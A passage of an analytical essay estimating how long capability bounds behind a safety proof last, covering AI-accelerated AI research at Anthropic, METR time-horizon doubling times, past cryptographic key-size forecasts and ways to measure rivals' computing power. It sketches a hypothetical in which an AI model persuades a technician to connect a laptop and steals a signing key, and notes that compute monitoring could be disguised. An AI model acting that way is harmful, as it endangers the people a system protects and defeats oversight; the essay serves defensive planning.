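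Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask when progress would go on accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, *Ȧ* the rate at which it improves, and *C* the capability of the resulting AI. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating by itself if

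ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The product measures the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and the AI then finds better algorithms. As algorithms improve, their percentage growth rate falls if the total is below 1 and stays constant if it is exactly 1.

### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

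In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged this condition and estimated that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to meet it. They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

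They acknowledge that the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true average further below the threshold. But the figure averages over more than a year, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did. They also acknowledge that they have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with AI capability, the factor the condition depends on most.

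Two months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times.

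This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, who asked whether progress would keep accelerating if people stopped adding computing power and researchers. Anthropic is still adding both. But a guarantee can fail without a self-sustaining loop. If the rival's rate of progress doubles, it takes half as long to reach the point where the guarantee fails.

Anthropic's position shifted within a few months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In August, the company said that its models had not reached this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic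 said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has seen only the public version.

Several of the most quoted figures come from Anthropic or its staff. The company says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic derived the figure from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic also says that no area it measured is fully autonomous. The figure measures the share of tasks that Claude leads, not the rate of progress, and the remaining tasks may be the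 ones that limit that rate.

In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, a doubling would pass the threshold if the new model were less than about 4.5 index points ahead of the old one. But this assumes that staff estimated their own productivity accurately. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report in May and judged that a similar survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately.

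The 1.9-fold figure is better evidence because it rests on test scores and METR did its own analysis, although Anthropic supplied the data and the index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

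The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. His reason is fair, but engineers elsewhere can't use the redacted details to set a bound.

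Engineers can't rely on public models to set a bound either, because those models may already be several months behind unreleased ones. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the scores of released models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models rule out that argument.

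### Could something slow the loop down?

AI may speed up some parts of research and leave others as slow as before. Amdahl's law describes how the slow parts limit the overall speedup. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the other half, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Staff could then feel 12 times as productive while the company's progress less than doubled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

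Computing power may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms pay off mainly in large training runs. In an extreme model of this, capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, and further improvements in *A* add nothing. In such a world, a ceiling on a rival's computing power would also put a ceiling on its self-improvement. But they offer another explanation of the evidence, which is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. A rival with a fixed supply of chips might look for a different kind and find it.

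METR reported no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration. That is weaker than evidence that no such bottlenecks exist, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

Even if the sceptics are right, a brief acceleration could void a guarantee. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of a process until another part holds it back. If software runs at half its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. A single doubling still breaks any bound with a margin of less than a factor of two, and the guarantee remains void after the growth stops.

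They also think AI is more likely, in the near term, to accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as software development and mathematics, than on everything at once. That would soften the impact on most of the economy, but not on the substation. An attacker can check immediately whether an exploit works, and the security of the signatures depends on a mathematical problem that nobody has learned to solve quickly. Narrow progress would therefore threaten two of the proof's three assumptions.

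### Why the bounds fail together

An increase in a rival's skill can undermine all three bounds. A more skilled rival finds vulnerabilities, such as Spectre, that a weaker one would miss, and it gets more done with each hour of computing. It can also earn or steal money to buy more chips.

The effect on the probabilities is large. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that rivals make a big jump in ability this year. If they do, each of the three bounds has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and if they don't, each has a 0.1 per cent chance. Each bound's overall chance of failing is then about 1 per cent. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. The actual chance is about 0.7 per cent, more than 7,000 times as high.

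The mistake affects only some designs. The substation proof needs all three bounds, so one failure voids it. The engineers can add the three failure probabilities and use 3 per cent for δ. That sum is an upper limit whether or not the failures are connected, and the true figure here is about 1.3 per cent. They go wrong when they build several barriers, claim that harm requires all of them to fail, and multiply the failure probabilities.

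Suppose a new model is much better at both hacking and persuasion. A rival uses it to find the fault in the controller's data service and complete the chain. Or the model persuades a technician to plug a laptop into the control room's network, and from there it reaches the machine that holds the signing key. It can then sign commands with the real key, so it doesn't need to forge a signature. The assumption about computing power is still true, but it no longer protects the town.

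The engineers might respond by installing a second controller with different software and requiring both to agree before any breaker moves. If each controller has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised by a rival in a given year, the engineers may want to claim that the chance for the pair is one in 10,000. But a rival that can find a chain of ten faults in one controller can probably find another chain in the second, and both would accept a command signed with the stolen key.

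## How long does a bound last, and how good have past estimates been?

If a rival's capability doubles at regular intervals, engineers can work out in advance when it will reach the break point. Let *c*₀ be its capability today, *d* its doubling time and *M* the margin, so that the break point is *M* times *c*₀. After a time *t*, the rival's capability is *c*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). It reaches the break point when 2^(*t*/*d*) = *M*, which gives the lifetime of the bound:

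*T* = *d* × log₂ *M*.

The logarithm is the number of doublings that fit inside the margin, which is one for a margin of 2, two for a margin of 4 and about 3.32 for a margin of 10. The margin therefore has to grow much faster than the lifetime. Raising the margin from 10 to 100 doubles the lifetime, but doubling it again requires a margin of 10,000.

The best-known doubling times for AI come from METR. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out each model's task horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models doubles every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

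| Doubling time | Margin of 2 | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 89 days | 296 days | 591 days | 887 days |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 131 days | 435 days | 870 days | 1,306 days |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 196 days | 651 days | 1,302 days | 1,953 days |

A tenfold margin runs out in under ten months at the fastest rate and in about 21 months at the slowest.

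### What task length leaves out

These lifetimes are based on task length, which is only a proxy for a rival's skill. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports much lower performance on messier, less structured tasks. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its own work to argue that the gap is widening. He says the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

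If Naam is right, a bound on persuasion may last longer than the table suggests, because talking a technician into something is a messy task with no clear score. His objection applies less to hacking, where success is easy to check.

A success rate of 50 per cent is also a poor threshold for a defender, because models still sometimes succeed at much longer tasks. In the original paper, the horizon at 80 per cent success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50 per cent. METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates, and a curve with that ratio implies that a model would still succeed about 12 per cent of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50 per cent horizon.

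Suppose the substation's engineers judge that the whole attack would take an expert 100 hours, and the best rival has a horizon of ten hours. Even with this tenfold margin, the rival would already succeed about once in eight attempts. For it to succeed only once in 100 attempts, the attack would have to be about 200 times as long as the horizon, though the curve may change shape at such lengths. Whatever its shape, the engineers have to set the break point at a success rate the town can tolerate, which is very low if rivals can retry.

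The starting level is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 131 days, such an error would move a bound's expiry by 157 days, so a tenfold margin might last from 278 to 593 days. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would move the expiry by only 44 days.

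For margins above about 4,000, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the starting level. The first affects every doubling, while the second shifts the date by the same amount whatever the margin.

### When growth speeds up or slows down

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that doubling times will stay constant. Suppose each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings then take *d*, 0.9*d*, 0.81*d* and so on, and *n* of them take

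*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, *n* doublings take *d* × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1. The table gives the lifetime of a bound in each case, as a multiple of the first doubling time, *d*.

| Margin | Each doubling 10% longer | Steady | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.72 | 3.32 | 2.95 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 9.97 | 6.50 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 57.3 | 20 | 8.8 |
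| No limit | Forever | Forever | 10 |

Acceleration shortens the life of a tenfold margin by about a ninth and that of a millionfold margin by more than half. In this model, no margin lasts longer than ten times the first doubling time, which is about three years and seven months if the first doubling takes 131 days. The model has the rival's capability becoming infinite at that point. Something would slow a real rival down before then, but it might already have passed the break point.

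If a new technique multiplies rivals' capability by *J* overnight, the bound's lifetime also shrinks by *d* × log₂ *J*. A fourfold jump, for example, shortens it by two doubling times.

Secrecy has a similar effect, because a date estimated from public models will be too late by the length of time the best models are kept unreleased. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's speed-up finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. By then, the earliest had been unreleased for about four months.

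### From a date to a probability

An engineer who puts METR's central estimate into the formula gets a date, *T*, with a roughly even chance that the bound will fail before then. It will fail early if the true doubling time is shorter than the estimate. To choose a safer date, the engineer needs the probability that the bound still holds at each earlier time.

A bound with margin *M* still holds at time *t* if the doubling time is longer than *t* / log₂ *M*. METR estimates the doubling time at 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. If that range is a 95 per cent interval and the logarithm of the doubling time is normally distributed, a tenfold margin has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 365 days, 79 per cent of lasting 400, 50 per cent of lasting 435 and 9 per cent of lasting 500. The risk that the bound has failed therefore reaches 5 per cent only ten weeks before it reaches 50 per cent.

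That calculation assumes that the trend should start in 2023. If the engineer gives equal weight to the trend since 2024, with the same relative spread, the chance that the bound lasts a year drops from 95 per cent to about 49 per cent. The starting year affects this result more than the statistical error within either trend does.

A growth curve also leaves out sudden breaks, such as the attack on SIKE. The engineer can account for these with the (1 − η)ⁿ rule from Dalrymple and colleagues, where η is the highest chance of an error in any one step. If the chance of a sudden break is 2 per cent each year, the chance of no such break in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent.

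Strictly, η must be the chance of an error in a step given that no earlier step had one. If the engineer knows only the overall chance for each step, the safe method is to add up the chances, which gives a slightly lower survival figure of 80 per cent.

The chance of a break may also rise as rivals get better at finding new methods. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every year, the probability that the bound lasts five years is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or 72 per cent. If the chance stayed at 1 per cent a year, that probability would be 95 per cent.

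### Key sizes with dates attached

Cryptographers have been estimating how long their bounds will hold for decades, so we can check how accurate some of those estimates were. Around 2000, Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* included a table of the key lengths needed for adequate security in each year up to 2050.

They started from DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key that came into use in 1977, and assumed that it was safe enough for businesses until 1982. Breaking a DES key takes about 500,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that carries out a million instructions per second. Lenstra and Verheul then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The amount of work that is out of reach in year *y* is therefore

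5 × 10⁵ × 2^((*y* − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((*y* − 1982)/10) MIPS-years.

Together, the two rates double an attacker's computing power about every 16 months. Estimates for RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, need a further correction because its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, and mathematicians keep finding better ways to do that. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that over 25 years, better methods had helped about as much as faster hardware. They assumed that the work needed to break a given RSA key would keep halving every 18 months. This shortens the attacker's effective doubling time to a little over eight months, so a millionfold margin lasts 14 years instead of 26.

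Lenstra and Verheul gave two sets of figures for elliptic-curve keys because experts disagreed about whether attacks would improve. Suppose the substation's control room signs its commands with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The key is good until 2044 if attacks improve as fast as those on RSA, or until about 2083, by the same formula, if they don't improve at all. Both estimates leave out quantum computers.

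### How the dates held up

The factorization of a 768-bit RSA key in 2009 is a fair test of Lenstra and Verheul's forecast, because it came afterward. Their formulas give about 600,000 MIPS-years for the work. The factorization took roughly a year on 2,000 processor cores running at 2 gigahertz, according to *Universal security*, by Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé. At Lenstra and Verheul's conversion rate, that is about 4 million MIPS-years, nearly seven times the forecast.

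Clock speed is a crude comparison across a decade, but newer cores do more in each cycle, so a better comparison would probably widen the gap. Factoring methods seem to have improved more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul assumed, which made their advice safer than they claimed. In their table, 768-bit keys are recommended only through 1994, 15 years before anyone published a factorization of one, and 829-bit keys only through 1996, though researchers didn't factor one until 2020.

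Lenstra and Verheul were deliberately cautious. When unsure, they usually underestimated the cost of an attack, and they thought it naive to assume that published attacks were the best anyone could do. They recount that in 1993 Michael Wiener presented a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Someone told him that he could have a similar machine, five years old, for 85 per cent of the price, suggesting that one had been built well before he presented his design.

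Wiener's design also provides a check on the hardware forecast. By a 1980 estimate, a $50 million machine could find a DES key in two days. A $1 million version would have taken 100 days, and 13 years of growth at Lenstra and Verheul's rate would have cut that to about six hours, which is within a factor of two of Wiener's figure.

The same extrapolation did worse for a machine actually built in 1998. The forecast for its $130,000 budget was 4.6 hours, but the machine took 112, about 24 times as long. Lenstra and Verheul repeat the explanation that the project was unusually small, and that each doubling of its budget would have made the machine four times as fast. The error was again on the safe side, since the attacker was slower than forecast.

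### Wrong about machines or wrong about methods?

A new attack showed that one of Lenstra and Verheul's dates was too optimistic. A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint, and it is broken if an attacker can find two messages with the same fingerprint. Lenstra and Verheul expected the 160-bit fingerprints of the hash function SHA-1 to be long enough until 2013, assuming that nobody would find a faster attack than trying messages until two matched, which takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that would need about 2⁶⁹ attempts, roughly 2,000 times fewer. According to Lenstra and Verheul's table, that level of security had been adequate only until 1998.

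They accounted for this possibility in their model only by assuming that people would stop using any function found to have a faster attack. They also cite the knapsack cryptosystems of the 1980s, which a new type of attack broke all at once.

Some estimates are wrong from the start. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA key. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, volunteers did it in about eight months with some 1,600 computers. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that this took no more than 5,000 MIPS-years of computing.

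Progress explains only part of the error in this forecast. At one doubling every 18 months, computers became about 2,600 times as fast in those 17 years. If methods improved equally quickly and the volunteers used 1,600 machines instead of one, the total gain is a factor of about ten billion. The forecast was off by several million times that much, so it must already have been badly wrong in 1977. Even the effort that finished work required can be hard to judge. When a team factored a 512-bit key in 1999, estimates published around the same time put the effort 100 times too high.

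Rivest tried again in 1999 with a puzzle called LCS35, which he designed to take 35 years, even allowing for faster chips. Solving it meant squaring a number about 80 trillion times, with each squaring depending on the result of the last, so using more computers wouldn't help. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. A separate team with specially programmed hardware expected to need about two months.

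Rivest's bound on the number of steps held, because nobody had found a way to skip any of the squarings. But each squaring took far less time than his bound assumed, and he said this was because hardware and software had both improved more than he predicted.

Estimates of what a quantum computer would need to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key have also fallen, although no one has built a machine that could do it. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million imperfect qubits (its basic units of memory) could factor the key in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the number of qubits to fewer than a million, with a running time of less than a week. On ordinary computers, Lenstra and colleagues estimate that factoring a 1,024-bit key would take up to two million core-years, and that a 2,048-bit key would be a billion times harder.

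The improvement came from better algorithms and better error correction. Gidney's newer design needs at least 20 times fewer qubits, but it may run about 20 times as long, so the total qubit-hours could be about the same. The reduction in qubits still matters for the lifetime of a key, because an attacker who can't build a machine with 20 million qubits may be able to build a smaller one and wait.

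In these cases, forecasts of specialised hardware were wrong by factors of about two and 24. New methods cut the resources needed for one attack 2,000-fold and broke other schemes completely. It therefore makes sense to model hardware progress as a trend, and progress in methods as a trend plus a yearly chance of a sudden break.

### The short record for AI

Recent estimates have mostly understated how fast AI is improving, so a guarantee that relies on them could fail sooner than expected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, the same figure as in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, the estimated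 doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

Suppose the substation's engineers had estimated in November 2025 how long a tenfold margin would last. With a doubling time of eight months, they would have expected the bound to hold until early 2028. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would hold only until early 2027, so three months of new evidence would have shortened their estimate by almost a year.

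AISI had checked whether the newer estimate depended on a single model, and found that leaving out any one gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. This kind of check measures how much a fit depends on each past result, but it can't predict the next one. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction, and that the two models may be either an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

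It is harder to tell whether this miss came from hardware or methods. AISI gave every model the same allowance of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, so longer runs don't explain the improvement. The models themselves improved, but the test results don't show whether larger training runs or better training methods were responsible.

METR's estimate changed because METR revised its tests. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the older set of tasks and 131 on the newer set, with mostly the same models, because older models scored lower and recent ones higher. With this change alone, a tenfold margin would last 435 days instead of 548. In the original paper, growth from 2023 to 2025 matched the rate since 2019 to within 11 per cent, so engineers at the time had little reason to base their estimates on the shorter period. On the newer tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is a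 third shorter than since 2019.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar difference. The firm estimated that AI hacking ability has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An engineer who wants a safe expiry date should use the faster recent rate, even though it is based on fewer models.

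At least one estimate has held so far. A chart that Poleg maintains from METR's results file, with models up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's January figure. This is only mild support, because a few new models can't change a three-year trend much.

Forecasts of slower growth have not done well. An online commentary on METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. That could still happen, but AISI's results since then are evidence against it.

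Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If a speedup in that range shortened a 131-day doubling time proportionally, a tenfold margin would last between 335 and 378 days. With METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's overall progress, it would last 229 days. The conversion is rough because METR's figure describes scores on an index, not task length.

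Errors of this kind may soon be harder to catch. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. If models pass nearly every task in a test, the results may not show that progress has sped up.

METR and AISI publish best estimates, whereas Lenstra and Verheul favoured the attacker when they were unsure. An engineer could be similarly cautious about AI. At METR's fastest rate, a tenfold margin lasts 296 days. If horizons are 2.3 times as long as METR measured, that falls to 189 days. Subtracting four months for models that nobody outside the company can test leaves about ten weeks. This is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes the worst at every step. The 768-bit keys similarly outlasted their recommended date by 15 years.

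## Can a bound be tied to measured computing power?

Outsiders can measure a rival's computing power more easily than its skill, because computing on a large scale takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings big enough to see from space. If the measurements are good enough, engineers can base a capability bound on them instead of guessing.

### Counting fans in satellite images

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public inventory of AI data centres. In late November 2026, it covered 99 data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.246 gigawatts.

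AI chips give off so much heat that most sites need cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat they can remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. About 80 per cent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but errors can be larger when analysts misidentify equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

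To convert power into computing power, the analysts also need to know which chips a site holds, since newer chips do more work per watt. They often infer this from what the owner was buying at the time. They give the result in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that was widely used in 2023 and 2024 and can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations a second. A wrong guess about the chips can change the estimate more than miscounting a fan. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, after the analysts concluded that it held a mixture of chips instead of a single model. The site's estimated power barely changed.

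The figures also go out of date quickly. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the site at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first. By the end of November, Colossus 2 was back in first place with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about a third more than in August.

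These figures describe what a site could do at full power. Average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, and outsiders often can't tell who is using a site. Colossus 2, for example, serves three companies.

### Chips that nobody has located

A bound has to cover every rival, so leaving a computing site out of an inventory matters more than making an error about a known site. Epoch AI estimates that its inventory covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW.

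Sales records cover more of the total but don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips the main designers have shipped. For most of its 90 per cent intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least. Bookkeeping mistakes can also be large. A correction in April 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total.

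Chip owners often rent their chips to others, so an engineer who wants to bound a particular rival needs to know how much computing power it uses, not just how much it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind between 1.0 and 2.5 million. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed several years of capacity figures, measured in electrical power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

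Estimates of computing power are less certain when owners hide their chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. One method starts with court cases and press reports of missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this total for false allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling. The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and a combined estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

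Customs data also suggest large-scale chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not show how many chips were involved.

Smuggling moves chips between owners without changing the total number that exist. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100-equivalents was roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. An engineer who assumes one rival controls the whole stock doesn't need to find every site or trace every shipment. This bound is very loose, but it may be tight enough for some purposes.

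### Reported training runs

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to work it out from published details. For one image model, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of running time on a V100 chip. Multiplying that time by the chip's peak speed, and assuming that training achieved 30 per cent of the peak, gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. For a language model, an analyst can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens of training text, then by six, if the developer publishes both numbers.

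The accuracy of a training compute estimate depends on how much the developer discloses. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval extends a factor of three either way when the details are public, a factor of ten when some are missing, and a factor of 31 when the estimate is mostly guesswork. GPT-4's estimate is in the last group, so the top of its range is almost 1,000 times the bottom.

In the summer of 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. There seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

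When developers disclose too little, analysts sometimes infer a model's training compute from its test scores. An engineer who wants to predict skill from compute can't use those estimates, because analysts produce them by assuming the relationship the engineer needs to check. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any such analysis.

### Verifying how rivals use their chips

Governments could require more information than outsiders can gather. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on developers' own figures. Neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check those figures or discover unreported runs.

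A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16. That might suit a regulator, but the threshold would rise as rivals trained larger models, so it can't serve as a fixed bound in a proof.

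Cloud companies could check some reports against their billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this as possible now, although the records don't cover companies that own their chips or customers who divide their work among several providers. Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use. It was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model when nobody tried to disguise their work, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such a disguise might reduce performance only slightly.

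Meters inside the chips would count operations directly. H100s already contain counters, but these were designed for debugging, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. One proposal would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip, so that the chip stops working when an authorised amount of computation runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. In April 2026, Ansari judged that such meters still needed research, and cited a review that had found no working prototypes. Development would take between 18 months and four years, and wide deployment another four years. Rivals could meanwhile keep their unmetered chips.

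Of the proposals, inspection deals most directly with chips a rival hasn't declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which every AI chip sits in a monitored building. Inspectors would have physical access, cameras and instruments would record what the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies are involved. For example, only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

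Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient for the chips that inspectors know about. Hidden sites are a harder problem. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and political obstacles. The political obstacles are considerable, since the treaties that would authorise such inspections were still concepts or in early talks in April 2026, according to Ansari.

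Ansari proposes that chips should at least reveal tampering, as seals on nuclear material do, because he doesn't expect anyone to build chips that a government can't tamper with. For a safety guarantee, that would be useful but limited, because the operator would learn only after the tampering that a bound may have failed.

### Converting operations into guesses

Even without inspections, available data can bound how many guesses a rival can make at a secret key. The 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 can perform about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations a second, or about 2⁹⁶ in a year at full capacity. If each operation could test one guess, the site could try every 80-bit key in seven minutes. Trying every 128-bit key would take 3.7 billion years, because there are about 2³² times as many of them as the site could test in a year.

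Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest site grew at that rate, then in about 24 years it could try every 128-bit key within a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record capacity of a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site could
 reach this point in 18 to 19 years.

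Errors in the data make little difference. A site with 1.4 times its estimated computing power is half a doubling ahead, or less than five months of growth at the slower rate. The loose bound from chip sales also works. The world's entire chip stock at the end of 2025 could perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations a year, which is still 28 doublings short, or about 21 years.

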